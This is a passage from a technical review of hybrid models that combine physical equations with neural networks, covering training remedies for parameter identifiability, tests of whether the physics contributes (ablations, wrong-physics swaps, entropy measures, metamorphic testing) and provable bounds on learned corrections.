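The method doesn't move θ in the second part because a loss that is flat in θ would mean that the data hardly determine θ. On the pendulum, moving θ as well increased its error from 0.0037 to 0.037, but this made little difference in most of the other tasks.

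A small example shows how this can favour the physics component. Let the truth be y = 2x, the physics component θx and the network w₁w₂x, with the mean of x² equal to 1. Any combination with θ + w₁w₂ = 2 fits exactly. If θ, w₁ and w₂ are all 1, the worst loss within a distance ρ = 0.1 of the network weights is 0.021. If θ = 2 and both weights are zero, it is 0.000025, so training moves towards a model in which the physics component makes the whole prediction. But if the network is wx, with a single weight, the worst loss is 0.01 for every θ, and the method can't distinguish between values of θ. The result therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes.

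Takeishi tested the method on six tasks, with five runs of each. The table gives the average parameter errors for four of them:

| Task | Ordinary training | Penalty on weights | Penalty on correction or gap | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.020 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.00093 | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Pendulum in images | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
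| Wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.019 |

In the first two tasks, which use additive models, both older penalties did better than the sharpness-aware method. The true diffusion rates were 0.001 and 0.005, so an error of 0.00028 is still considerable. The sharpness-aware method's clearest success was on the Duffing oscillator, where its error was 0.013, compared with 0.134 for a penalty on the weights and 0.187 for a penalty on the correction.

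The sixth task was a light tunnel with nine unknown parameters. Takeishi compared the direction of the estimated parameters with that of the reference values, because the data cannot determine their overall scale. The sharpness-aware method scored 0.98, the gap penalty 0.96 and ordinary training 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. Takeishi writes that the older methods did not work well on the three non-additive tasks, but the gap penalty corrected most of the error in both tunnels.

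A more serious reservation about all these figures is that Takeishi reports the model with the lowest parameter error for every method, because the prediction error does not reliably identify the best one. Someone who doesn't know the true parameter can't choose this way, so they may do worse than these results, which show what each method can achieve with well-chosen settings. It helps that the parameter error was not very sensitive to ρ within the usual range. Takeishi also acknowledges that the method may not find the correct value without specific assumptions about how the data arose.

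### Learn from several samples of one system

Ye and colleagues look for extra information in how samples are grouped. They study generative models, which describe each observation as the result of hidden numbers drawn from a probability distribution. In their pendulum example, the pendulum's frequency is a hidden number with a physical meaning. The network has three more hidden numbers, which should represent friction and the strength and frequency of an external force.

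Earlier theory by Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) implies that data cannot determine the network's hidden numbers if their distribution is the same for every sample. Suppose two hidden numbers are drawn independently from standard normal distributions. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives a new pair with the same distribution, and the network can undo the rotation before predicting, so both pairs fit the data equally well. Ye and colleagues apply this result only to the learned component.

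Ye and colleagues' remedy is meta-learning, in which the model learns from many related systems how to adapt to a new one. For each system, the distribution of the network's hidden numbers depends on a few context samples, and training maximises the likelihood of the system's remaining samples. They prove that the data now determine the hidden numbers up to a linear transformation if the mapping from hidden numbers to observations is one-to-one and the systems are sufficiently varied. With d hidden numbers and e statistics for each, the proof requires at least de + 1 different systems. For three normally distributed numbers, each with a mean and a variance, that is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. In their simulations, the correlation between learned and true hidden numbers rose above 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off from eight.

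They compared their model with versions of the two older penalties:

| Pendulum with friction and external force | APHYNITY | Gap penalty | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the physics parameter | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Correlation of learned and true hidden numbers | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on the observed motion | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Squared error from a new starting position | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |

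All three models reproduced the observed motion well, but only the meta-learning model could predict the same pendulum's motion from another starting position. Part of its advantage may come from the context samples, which give it more information about each system than the other models receive.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the physics parameter is correct. In tests on a simulated double pendulum, where the model's physics component assumed the wrong ratio of masses, the squared error in the gravity parameter was almost the same with meta-learning (0.39) as with the gap penalty (0.40). The method also requires the modeller to know which samples belong together. For videos of a real double pendulum, Ye and colleagues used the samples immediately before each sample as its context.

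### Simulate cases outside the data

Wehenkel and colleagues (2023), whose work Ye and colleagues summarise, use the physics component to create more training data. They set its parameters to values outside the training distribution, simulate the outcomes with the trained hybrid and continue training on the simulated cases. A hydrologist with data only from basins with k between 15 and 25 days could set k to 5 or 40 days and simulate the flow.

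Training the hybrid model on cases it has simulated itself can prepare the learned component for new conditions, but only if both the equation and the learned correction remain valid there. The simulated cases contain no new measurements, so if the first round of training has left the model with half the true value of k and a correction that compensates for the error, further training on the model's own output will reinforce both.

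### Match the network to the data

A network with fewer parameters has less freedom to replace the physics. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) limits the network's size by considering only networks with at least four observations for every fitted parameter. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto fit each candidate together with the physics and calculate how strongly the predictions respond to every parameter and weight, which gives an approximate confidence interval for each one. They then rank the candidates by prediction error, number of parameters and width of the intervals.

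The calculation can show that the physics and the network have the same effect on the output. If the river flow is S/k from the physics plus a correction wS from the network, its derivative is S with respect to both 1/k and w. The data therefore determine only the sum 1/k + w, and neither term has a finite confidence interval.

In one test, the researchers simulated an epidemic and gave the models only the number of infected people. A network had to supply the transmission rate, which changed over time. Their method selected a model with eight fitted parameters, while a conventional search based on prediction error selected one with 34. Both models reproduced the epidemic curves to within about 1%, but the error in the transmission rate was 0.16% for the smaller model and 20.35% for the larger one.

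Variety in the data mattered more than quantity. With 60 measurements from one outbreak, the widest confidence interval was 1757% of the estimate. Using 80 measurements from the same outbreak reduced it to 474%, but splitting the 80 evenly between two outbreaks with different starting conditions reduced it to 17%. In the standard epidemic equations, infections grow at the transmission rate times the susceptible share of the population, minus the recovery rate. If both rates are unknown, an error in one can offset an error in the other in a single outbreak, but the same errors don't cancel in a second outbreak where the susceptible share changes differently.

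The advantage was much smaller in another test, on two interacting species with sparse and noisy data. The errors in the two interaction functions were 3.8% and 2.0%, against 5.5% and 2.3% for a conventional hybrid. All four tests used simulated data, and the methods differ in how they fit a model as well as in how they choose its size. Size alone can't explain the gain in the epidemic test, because the conventional search also tried the same two-neuron network but recovered the transmission rate less accurately.

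The approach also assumes that a small network can represent the missing effect. If it can't, the confidence intervals may be narrow around a wrong value. For example, fitting θx to x + x² without a network gives an estimate of θ close to 1.75 instead of the true value of 1, and the estimate becomes more precise with each additional measurement.

### Teach the model the direction of an effect

Experts often know that one treatment has a larger effect than another without knowing either effect exactly. *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to predict blood glucose during exercise in people with type 1 diabetes. The physics component is a simplified version of an established simulator of glucose and insulin.

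The data are misleading because people often take insulin shortly before they eat. In one case, a hybrid model wrongly inferred that carbohydrates lower blood glucose. This hybrid kept the simulator's list of which quantities may influence which, but networks replaced the equations themselves. Suppose the original equation is

ds/dt = −as + bx + c

with b positive, so that raising x raises s. If a network f(s, x) replaces the right-hand side, s still depends on the same quantities, but nothing prevents f from falling when x rises.

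To correct this, Zou and colleagues added a causal loss. For each exercise session, the model predicts the average glucose under three alternatives, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate. A softmax converts the three predictions into probabilities, and the causal loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the alternative that experts know produces the highest glucose. The total is

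(1 − α) · prediction loss + α · causal loss

Suppose the predictions for the three amounts are 150, 152 and 155 mg/dL and the softmax uses them without rescaling. The correct alternative then has a probability of 95%, and the causal loss is 0.05. If the predictions are in the opposite order, its probability is 0.6% and the loss is 5.1.

Zou and colleagues had data from 94 exercise sessions by 32 people. When trained only on prediction error, more flexible hybrids chose the wrong alternative more often. Most of the pure networks did worse than random guessing, which is wrong two thirds of the time. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the hybrids made very few of these mistakes, and their glucose predictions remained about as accurate.

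The test used new sessions but the same kinds of alternatives as the training, so it shows that the models learned these particular orderings, not that they would order other treatments correctly. A model can also order treatments correctly and still get the size of the effect wrong. In the calculation above, a predicted rise of 5 mg/dL almost eliminates the causal loss, even if the true rise is 50.

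### Give the network less to control

Modellers can also limit the learned component before training, for example by withholding inputs. A correction to the river flow that depends only on temperature cannot directly supply the −S/20 that would hide a k of 10 days, but it can partly do so if storage and temperature follow the same seasons. Restricting the inputs also does not ensure that the remaining ones have effects of the right sign, as the glucose example shows.

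Another way is to let fewer parameters vary over time. A network that sets k every day has 365 values to fit a year of daily flows. With one value for each month, it has 12 and can no longer correct each day separately. This assumes that the basin responds the same way throughout each month.

Narrowing a parameter's allowed range limits the error a wrong value can cause. In the earlier example, with k between 10 and 40 days, the predicted flow at 300 mm of storage ranged from 11 to 23 mm a day. If independent evidence puts k between 15 and 25 days, the predictions range from 13.4 to 17.7 mm a day, though the data still can't determine k within that range.

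### Which assumptions can be checked?

Each of these remedies selects one model from many that fit by adding an assumption. Checking the assumption requires information from outside the training data:

| Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The missing effect is uncorrelated with the effect of the parameter | Measure the parameter separately |
| The fit without a network gives the right parameter | Measure the parameter separately |
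| The correct parameter leaves the network the simplest task | No direct check, only a separate measurement of the parameter |
| Certain samples come from the same system | Consult the records of the experiment |
| The model remains valid in the simulated cases | Take measurements under those conditions |
| A small network can represent the missing effect | Run experiments under different conditions, which can refute this but not prove it |
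| One treatment has a larger effect than another | Run a controlled trial |
| An input has no effect, or a parameter stays within a range | Vary the input or measure the parameter separately |

Even when the data are sufficient to find the physical coefficient, the modeller has to know which measurements to use. For y = x + x², the ratio y/x is 1 + x, so a measurement at x = 0.01 gives 1.01, very close to the physical coefficient of 1. Training on x between 0 and 1 can include this point and still produce θ = 1.75. To rely on this point, the modeller has to know that the missing effect is negligible when x is small.

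## How can one test whether the physics is doing the work?

The training methods described so far rest on assumptions that may be false, so a modeller also has to test the finished model. The learned component can override the physics even when the prediction error is low. The modeller would start by comparing only the scores of several models, and then examine how the hybrid works internally.

### Compare with each part alone

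A hybrid model can be compared with two baselines. The first is the same kind of network, trained on the same data but without the physics component. The second is the physics component alone, with constant parameters tuned as well as possible. If the hybrid beats both by more than the variation between training runs, combining the two components improves the predictions. If it only matches the tuned physics, the network is unnecessary. If it only matches the network, the physics has not improved the predictions, although it may still keep long runs stable or supply a quantity that nobody measures.

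Both models that a hybrid is compared with need as much care as the hybrid itself. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) revisited the hybrid river models of the NonSense experiment. This time they fitted the physics-only models to all British basins together instead of to each basin separately, and these models scored somewhat lower than before. A hybrid compared with them would therefore appear to gain more from its network.

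Details unrelated to physics can also handicap the pure network. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained graph closures and working-point conditioning for a fast surrogate*, built a hybrid that predicts the width of the electron beam in a particle accelerator. To make the comparison fair, they used the data to set the pure network's output range for the beam width. At all 16 machine settings they tested, this lowered the error at the start of training by a factor of 2.2 to 8.5 and affected the speed of training more than any physics component did. The remaining differences in accuracy between the hybrid and the pure network varied with the machine setting and with how densely the beam was observed. The electrons interact only weakly in this part of the accelerator, so the physics may matter more elsewhere.

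The same study includes a quick way to check a hard constraint without training the model. The electrons in a bunch repel each other, but a bunch cannot push itself, so these forces must add up to zero. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the forces cancel in a model with random weights. When they removed the symmetry that enforces such rules, the violations grew by five to eight orders of magnitude. This check shows that the constraint holds by construction, but it doesn't show whether the constraint improves the predictions.

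### How often are the baselines too weak?

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, audited papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and compare its speed with that of a conventional solver. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat the conventional solver, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. A fair comparison, by their rules, has to:

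- compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time
- use an efficient conventional method for the equation in question

Speed comparisons require equal accuracy because a conventional solver can also give up accuracy for speed. In two dimensions, a grid eight times as coarse has 1/64 as many cells and often allows time steps eight times as long, so the solver can run about 500 times faster.

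McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the conventional solver outperformed the network. In one of the other three, the network's advantage shrank from a factor of 1,000 to 7. An earlier flow solver by Kochkov and colleagues was 80 times faster than its original baseline but slightly slower than a stronger one.

They also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. Of the 76 papers that claimed a gain in speed or cost, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are usually much slower than conventional solvers, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract. However, the audit covers only fluid equations, and McGreivy and Hakim judged the baselines themselves. It also concerns speed, while most claims for hybrid models concern accuracy.

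Yang and Wang (2026) later found the same problem in topology optimisation, which decides where to place material so that a structure is, for example, as stiff as possible. In *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, they tested a network whose published running times imply a 134-fold speed-up on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. On their own workstation, the speed-up was 78.6-fold. It fell to 18.6-fold against an efficient version of the same conventional algorithm, and to 3.47-fold when they stopped that algorithm as soon as its design was as stiff as the network's. They chose the stopping point after the runs, which gives the conventional method its best case.

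Language models judged that 8 of 28 speed comparisons in published articles lacked evidence of equal design quality, while Yang and Wang's own review counted 11, so such audits evidently depend on who does the judging. Including training in the comparison can also change the result. In one application re-examined in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a 440-fold speed-up per prediction fell to about 1.5-fold once the whole task was counted.

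### Replace the physics with a wrong version

A hybrid can outperform fair competitors for reasons unrelated to the content of its equations. To test whether the equations matter, the modeller replaces the physics component with an implausible one and retrains the hybrid. If the score drops clearly, the original equations contributed to the prediction. If it drops only slightly, as in the NonSense experiment, the hybrid's original score is weak evidence for those equations.

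This test is still needed when a hybrid model beats a pure network, because wrong physics can also improve predictions. *Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning* (2026) deliberately used an incorrect solubility model in a soft constraint. With a moderate weight, the penalty could still improve the predictions, which the paper attributes to the information the equations carry about smoothness and relations between the variables. With a large weight, the error rose.

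### Remove one assumption at a time

When the physics does help, the modeller can remove its assumptions one by one to find out which of them is responsible. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, did this for a popular kind of physics-based model. A Hamiltonian neural network predicts a system's total energy H from its positions q and momenta p. The motion then follows from the derivatives of H:

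dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

These models had predicted motion much better than neural ordinary differential equations, in which the network returns the rates of change directly. Researchers usually credited energy conservation. Gruver and colleagues tested this explanation and three others on simulated pendulums, with predictions 20 times as long as the training sequences:

- **Energy conservation.** A Hamiltonian network keeps its own learned energy constant, which need not be the true energy. When the two kinds of model had the same error in the predicted motion, they violated the true energy by about the same amount.
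- **Symplectic structure.** This property, which all motion derived from an energy has, preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta. Adding it to the ordinary network through a penalty brought no real benefit.
- **Second-order structure.** Positions change only through velocities, so the network has to learn only the accelerations. Giving the ordinary network this rule closed most of the gap.
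- **Simpler coordinates.** A gap remained for chains of pendulums described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the accelerations. For pendulums on springs, described by ordinary x and y coordinates, the gap disappeared.

The simpler assumption also worked where energy is not conserved. With friction, the second-order network matched a Hamiltonian model with extra terms for energy loss. On simulated robots that touch the ground, plain Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones, and the second-order network did best. But for a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, the ordinary network without any of these additions had the lowest error.

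This only appears to contradict the water simulations of Bigi and colleagues, in which forces that did not conserve energy heated the water. Their direct-force model already had second-order structure, because the simulation turns forces into accelerations. Comparing it with a model that conserves energy therefore isolates the effect of conservation better than a comparison with an ordinary neural differential equation does, and that effect was large.

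The length of the run probably explains the two results. Suppose the rates of change that a network predicts are wrong by at most δ. Gruver and colleagues prove that the error in the true energy after time T is then less than

T · δ · (largest value of ‖∇H‖)

This limit grows steadily with time. A Hamiltonian network also has a second limit, because the difference between its learned energy and the true energy can change between two states by at most δ times the distance between them. If the motion stays within a region of diameter D, the energy error cannot exceed δD. The second limit may be too loose to matter over a short run, but it prevents a steady drift over a long one.

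Later work still credits symplectic structure. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) reports far less energy drift for a pendulum than with a baseline network. This would be evidence against the findings of Gruver and colleagues only if the baseline also computed changes in position from velocity. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) is better suited to the question because it replaces the Hamiltonian part first with a network that is still symplectic, and then with one that has no physics.

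### Switch the network off

The next test checks what the trained hybrid relies on. If the network adds a correction to the physics output, the modeller sets this correction to zero. The physics should then predict about as well as tuned physics alone. In the earlier river example, the model with k = 10 fails because it predicts twice the measured flow without its correction. A model with a wrong parameter can still pass if it was trained with a penalty on the correction.

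The modeller can't simply remove a network that sets the parameters, but can freeze each parameter at its average. In the earlier two-day example, freezing k at its average of 15.25 days changes the flows from 4 and 20 mm to 6.6 and 7.0 mm, so the change in k had produced the flood.

Retraining a hybrid without one of its parts tests whether it needs that part. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) describes a version that has no network and only rescales the physics forecast to fit the data. Within the forecast range considered, this version did almost as well as the full hybrid for everything except temperature.

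The effect of removing the physics can depend on how far ahead the model predicts. In *HybridOM* (2026), an ocean model, removing the physics solver made little difference to 10-day forecasts, but the solver was the main factor preventing drift over 50 days. Modellers should therefore run this test on forecasts as long as the ones people will use.

### Plot what the network sets

Freezing the parameters shows that their changes matter, but not what those changes do. To find out, the modeller plots the parameters and the contents of the stores over time. Parameters that stay nearly constant, or change slowly for a known physical reason, suggest that the model is using the physics. A parameter that jumps with every storm, or follows the contents of a store, suggests that the learned component is overriding the physics.

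Álvarez Chaves and colleagues give a striking example from basin 73014 in Britain. With constant parameters, the three stores of the NonSense model smooth out the flow far too much. In the hybrid, the network bypassed two of the stores:

- It adjusted the drainage of the baseflow store so that the amount of water in it hardly changed. Water then leaves this store about as fast as it arrives.
- It made the soil's capacity follow the amount of water in the soil. Any water above the capacity leaves at once, so new water passed straight through.

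The model now worked roughly as a single store with a delay, although every store in it still conserved water. Its average soil capacity was 83.5 mm, compared with 398.6 mm in the model with constant parameters.

The standard model, SHM, needed little correction in this basin, and its predicted flow looked much the same with and without the network. But the hybrid left its baseflow store unused and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store, which nobody could have noticed from the flow alone.

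### Measure how much the network varies

Inspecting plots for hundreds of basins is impractical, so Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also looked for a single number. They assume that a network attached to correct physics needs to vary the parameters only a little, while one attached to wrong physics has to keep varying them.

They measure this variation by its entropy, which is low when values cluster tightly and high when they spread out. For a quantity X with probability density p(x), the entropy is

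H(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

A parameter spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0. If it is spread evenly over a range of only 0.1, its entropy is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Negative values are normal for continuous quantities.

The density is hard to estimate when many quantities vary together. With 64 quantities, a histogram with just two bins for each would have about 2 × 10¹⁹ cells, while the test period from 1998 to 2008 has 4,018 days. The researchers therefore used a nearest-neighbour estimate, which treats each day as a point in space:

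H ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(m) + log c + (d/N) · Σᵢ log ρᵢ

N is the number of points, d the number of quantities, and ρᵢ the distance from point i to its m-th nearest neighbour. The constant c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. The entropy is low when the points lie close together.

Comparing the joint entropy of the parameters is misleading when models have different numbers of parameters. Suppose a model gains one superfluous parameter that the network keeps almost constant, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If this parameter is normally distributed and independent of the others, the joint entropy falls by 5.5 nats, even though the network varies the other parameters as much as before. The measure also cannot be applied to a pure LSTM, which has no physics parameters.

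Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the numbers between −1 and 1 that it passes to its output layer. This puts models with the same number of hidden states on one scale, with the pure LSTM as the reference. A hybrid model's entropy should be lower than the pure LSTM's if the physics helps and higher if it hinders.

### Fit data with a known answer

Before trusting a hybrid model of a real river, the modeller can generate artificial data from known equations and check whether training recovers the right parameters. If training fails to do so even when the physics component is correct, there is little reason to believe the parameters it finds in real data.

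Álvarez Chaves and colleagues took rain and evaporation from five British basins and generated the flow with a single store:

Q = S^β/k, with β = 1.2 and k = 24

A third parameter, α = 0.8, multiplied the evaporation. They then trained an LSTM with ten hidden states alone and with different physics components:

| Physics component | Parameters after training | Entropy compared with the pure LSTM |
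|---|---|---|
| The true model | Almost constant, at the right values | Lower |
| The true model with a superfluous threshold | Threshold at zero, the others right | Lower |
| One linear store with an overflow | Varied with the flow | Higher |
| Two linear stores in a row | Varied with the flow | Higher still |

All the models fitted the flow almost perfectly, so the score could not distinguish right equations from wrong ones, but the parameters did.

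In the third case, k varies because Q = S/k reproduces the true flow only if k = S/Q = 24 · S^(−0.2). That is 15.1 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. Consistent with this, the network lowered k at high flow and raised it at low flow.

These artificial data contained no measurement errors, and two of the physics components contained the true physics exactly. Real physics components are incomplete, so a harder test generates the data with the full equations and gives the hybrid only a reduced version. Ye and colleagues did this for their simulated pendulums and also varied the parameters of the missing part from case to case. Passing this test shows only that the method can handle that particular gap in the physics.

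### Results for 671 rivers

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues compared a pure LSTM with three hybrids on real rivers in 671 British basins. Every LSTM had 64 hidden states. The last column of the table follows from the formula above, because multiplying the distances in 64 dimensions by a factor raises the entropy by 64 times the logarithm of that factor.

| Model | Median entropy (nats) | Typical distance between neighbouring points |
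|---|---|---|
| Pure LSTM | −151.2 | 1 |
| Hybrid with NonSense | −128.2 | 1.4 |
| Hybrid with SHM, the standard model | −113.1 | 1.8 |
| Hybrid with the single store, or bucket | −111.0 | 1.9 |

The pure LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the basins. SHM, which a hydrologist would choose, had the lowest in only eight basins. In 11 basins, all three hybrids had lower entropy than the pure LSTM. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the physics mostly made prediction harder, and that the hybrids predicted well because the network compensated for it.

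NonSense has low entropy despite its absurd equations. The researchers caution that low entropy can also mean that the structure was easy to rewrite. In basin 73014, the NonSense hybrid had the lowest entropy of all the models, although its network had bypassed two of the stores. Low entropy therefore counts in favour of the physics only if the plots show that the parameters are nearly constant.

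High entropy is ambiguous as well. In another experiment, the network could vary only one of SHM's eight parameters, β. It had much less freedom to override the physics and improved the predictions only slightly, yet its entropy was much higher than when it could vary all eight. The entropy evidently measures how much the network's internal states vary rather than how much of the physics it has overridden.

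The comparison between models has two further weaknesses. First, the models compared in the artificial examples predicted equally well, but over the 671 basins the hybrids predicted less well than the pure LSTM, as the researchers acknowledge. Second, entropy depends on the scale of the hidden states, which the predictions don't determine. If all the hidden states were half as large and the weights that read them twice as large, the predictions would stay the same, but the entropy would fall by 64 × log 2 ≈ 44 nats, more than the gap between the pure LSTM and the bucket hybrid. Every network's hidden states lie between −1 and 1, but some networks may use more of that range than others.

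The plots are therefore stronger evidence than the ranking. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, likewise advise modellers to check what happens inside such a hybrid before calling it interpretable.

The method also works for networks that take a physics model's output as an input. NonSense again did best, and its output lowered the LSTM's entropy in close to 80% of the basins, so an input can evidently be useful to a network without being physically correct.

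### Check a quantity the model never trained on

A hybrid's stores should agree with measurements that were not used in training. This test is informative only if a model with wrong physics would fail it. The earlier soil moisture comparison did not meet this condition, because NonSense did almost as well as the standard model. The snow data from Colorado, however, did reveal a fault.

The modeller should therefore apply the test to the wrong version too, and compare amounts and timing as well as correlations. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues add that, after training, a store may no longer do what its name describes. In basin 73014, comparing the "baseflow store" with groundwater measurements would have been meaningless.

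In mathematical problems, the modeller may know exactly what the internal quantity should be. Huang and colleagues retrained a network designed to learn a Green's function, which describes how a source at one point affects the solution at another. In their test problem, the function had to be symmetric and satisfy a boundary condition. The network's predictions had an error of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but the function it had learned was asymmetric and violated the boundary condition.

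### Change an input whose effect is known

The last test, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, is to change an input and check how the prediction changes. If experts know the direction of the effect, they can run this test without measuring the new outcome.

For the single store with 100 mm of water and k = 20 days, 10 mm of extra rain should raise the flow from 5 to 5.5 mm a day. If the network responds by raising k to 25 days, the flow falls to 4.4 mm a day. The water balance still holds, but the model fails because more rain has produced less flow that day.

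*Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares machine-learning models with conventional river models in this way. The machine-learning models fitted the records better, but their responses to changed inputs did not always match expectations, and even the direction of a response could depend on the training data. In some cases all the models passed but disagreed about the size of the effect, so a pass supports the direction of a prediction more than its size.

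The experts' expectation must also be right. More rain should not reduce the flow of a natural river, but the effect of warming on a particular month's flow depends on snow, soil and plants. A surprising response may reveal a mistake in the experts' reasoning rather than a fault in the model.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a water agency has a hybrid for a mountain river. An LSTM sets the daily parameters of three stores, for snow, soil and groundwater, and trained only on river flow. The following results are invented:

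| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | NSE of 0.84, give or take 0.01 between training runs |
| Pure LSTM | 0.85 |
| Tuned physics alone | 0.75 |
| Soil and groundwater stores in the wrong order | 0.83 |
| All parameters frozen at their averages | 0.48 |
| Only the snow parameters frozen | 0.83 |
| Plots | Snow parameters nearly constant, groundwater parameter jumps with every storm |
| Artificial data from the same three stores | All parameters correct to within 3% |
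| Measured snow, not used in training | Error of 10%, or 45% with an implausible melting rule |
| 2 °C of warming, same precipitation | Earlier snowmelt, but more flow in August |

The physics does not improve the flow forecasts. The hybrid and the pure LSTM differ no more than two training runs of the same model do. The groundwater store also fails its tests, because putting it in the wrong place hardly lowers the score and its parameter changes with every storm. When the parameters are fixed at their averages, the model predicts much worse than a tuned physical model with no learned component, so those averages do not describe the basin.

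The snow store's parameters, by contrast, barely change, and freezing them hardly reduces accuracy. Its contents also agree with measurements that a model with a bad melting rule doesn't match. The agency can therefore reasonably use the hybrid to estimate how much snow is left, which the pure LSTM doesn't provide without further training.

The agency should not use the hybrid to predict flow in a warmer climate. Earlier snowmelt and more evaporation would normally reduce the flow in August, but the model predicts an increase. Training recovered the parameters from artificial data, so the training method is probably not the cause. The groundwater equation or the rainfall record is more likely. The agency could hold the groundwater parameter constant, retrain the hybrid and see in which storms the errors return.

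## What can be proved about a hybrid model, and what has to be monitored in use?

The tests described so far check a model on a limited number of cases. The water agency could try its hybrid on ten thousand storms and still miss the one that makes it fail. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, but it supports only the claim it was written for. People often confuse four claims about hybrid models:

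| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The output satisfies the stated constraint | A proof from the model's design, as with HardNet's correction layer |
| The learned correction stays below a bound | A limit built into the network, or a calculation from its trained weights |
| The prediction is close to the true solution of the stated equations | A bound on the residual over the whole region, and a proof of how fast errors can grow |
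| The stated equations describe the world | Measurements under the conditions in question |

A model can satisfy any of these claims and fail the next. In the single store, the water balance can close on a day when the network changes the outflow by 50 mm. The network's correction can be tiny even when the computer solves the equation in steps that are too coarse. An exact solution of Q = S/20 is still wrong for a basin that drains in ten days.

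### A bound on the learned correction

Suppose the physics pulls a quantity x back towards zero while a network g pushes it around:

dx/dt = −ax + g(x), with |g(x)| ≤ b

The network can add at most b to the rate at which |x| changes, so |x| changes at a rate of at most −a|x| + b. Solving this gives

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−at) + (b/a)(1 − e^(−at))

In the long run, x is therefore within b/a of zero, which is 0.25 when a = 2 and b = 0.5. If x starts at 1, the bound is 0.35 at t = 1 and 0.252 at t = 3.

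This holds for any weights, as long as |g| never exceeds b. A modeller can guarantee that by passing the network's output through the function tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, and multiplying by b. Without this limit, the network could learn g(x) = 3x. With a = 2, the equation would then become dx/dt = x, and x would grow without bound.

The earlier calculation for a daily error of 0.1 mm in the single store also applies to a correction of at most 0.1 mm a day. With k = 20 days, the correction never moves the storage more than 2 mm from what the physics alone would give. This does not limit the hybrid's error, because if the physics alone is 50 mm too low, the hybrid is still at least 48 mm too low.

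A bound also limits how far the network can override a parameter. In the earlier example, where a free correction allowed every k to fit, the river carried 7 mm a day at a storage of 140 mm. If the correction can't exceed 1 mm a day in either direction, the physics has to supply between 6 and 8 mm a day, so k must lie between 17.5 and 23.3 days. However, the network can then no longer correct an error in the physics larger than 1 mm a day.

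### Landing a drone

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) proved a bound of this form for a four-rotor drone in *Neural Lander*. Near the ground, air from the rotors produces extra lift, which makes precise landing difficult. The equations of motion contain gravity, rotor thrust and an unknown aerodynamic force. A network estimates this force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands, and the controller accounts for it when setting the thrust.

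But the estimate and the motor commands depend on each other, so the controller calculates each new command from the estimate for the previous one. The commands settle only if changing them has a small enough effect on the estimate. Shi and colleagues therefore limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that causes it.

They do this with spectral normalisation. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, which can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a certain factor. Training divides the weights by this factor and rescales them so that the factors of all layers multiply to a chosen limit γ. Their network has five such tables, so with γ = 32, for example, each could stretch a difference by at most a factor of 2.

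Shi and colleagues prove that the tracking error, a combination of the errors in position and velocity, shrinks exponentially until it is within

ε_m / (λ − L_a·ρ)

Here ε_m is the largest error in the estimated force, λ is the controller's smallest gain, and L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant. ρ limits how much the motor commands change in one step, relative to the tracking error. The bound again has the form b/a, with ε_m as b and the denominator as a. A network that reacts more steeply (larger L_a) makes the denominator smaller, and once L_a·ρ reaches λ there is no bound.

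The theorem assumes a value for ε_m rather than deriving one. Shi and colleagues justify the assumption with evidence that networks generalise well to data similar to their training data. The network's Lipschitz constant could help to calculate ε_m, but only together with an assumption about how sharply the real aerodynamic force can change. For example, if neither the estimated nor the real force changes by more than 2 newtons per metre of height, and there is a measurement within 5 cm of every height, then the error between measurements can exceed the largest measured error by at most (2 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.2 newtons. However, the network has 12 inputs, and covering every combination of ten values of each would take 10¹² measurements.

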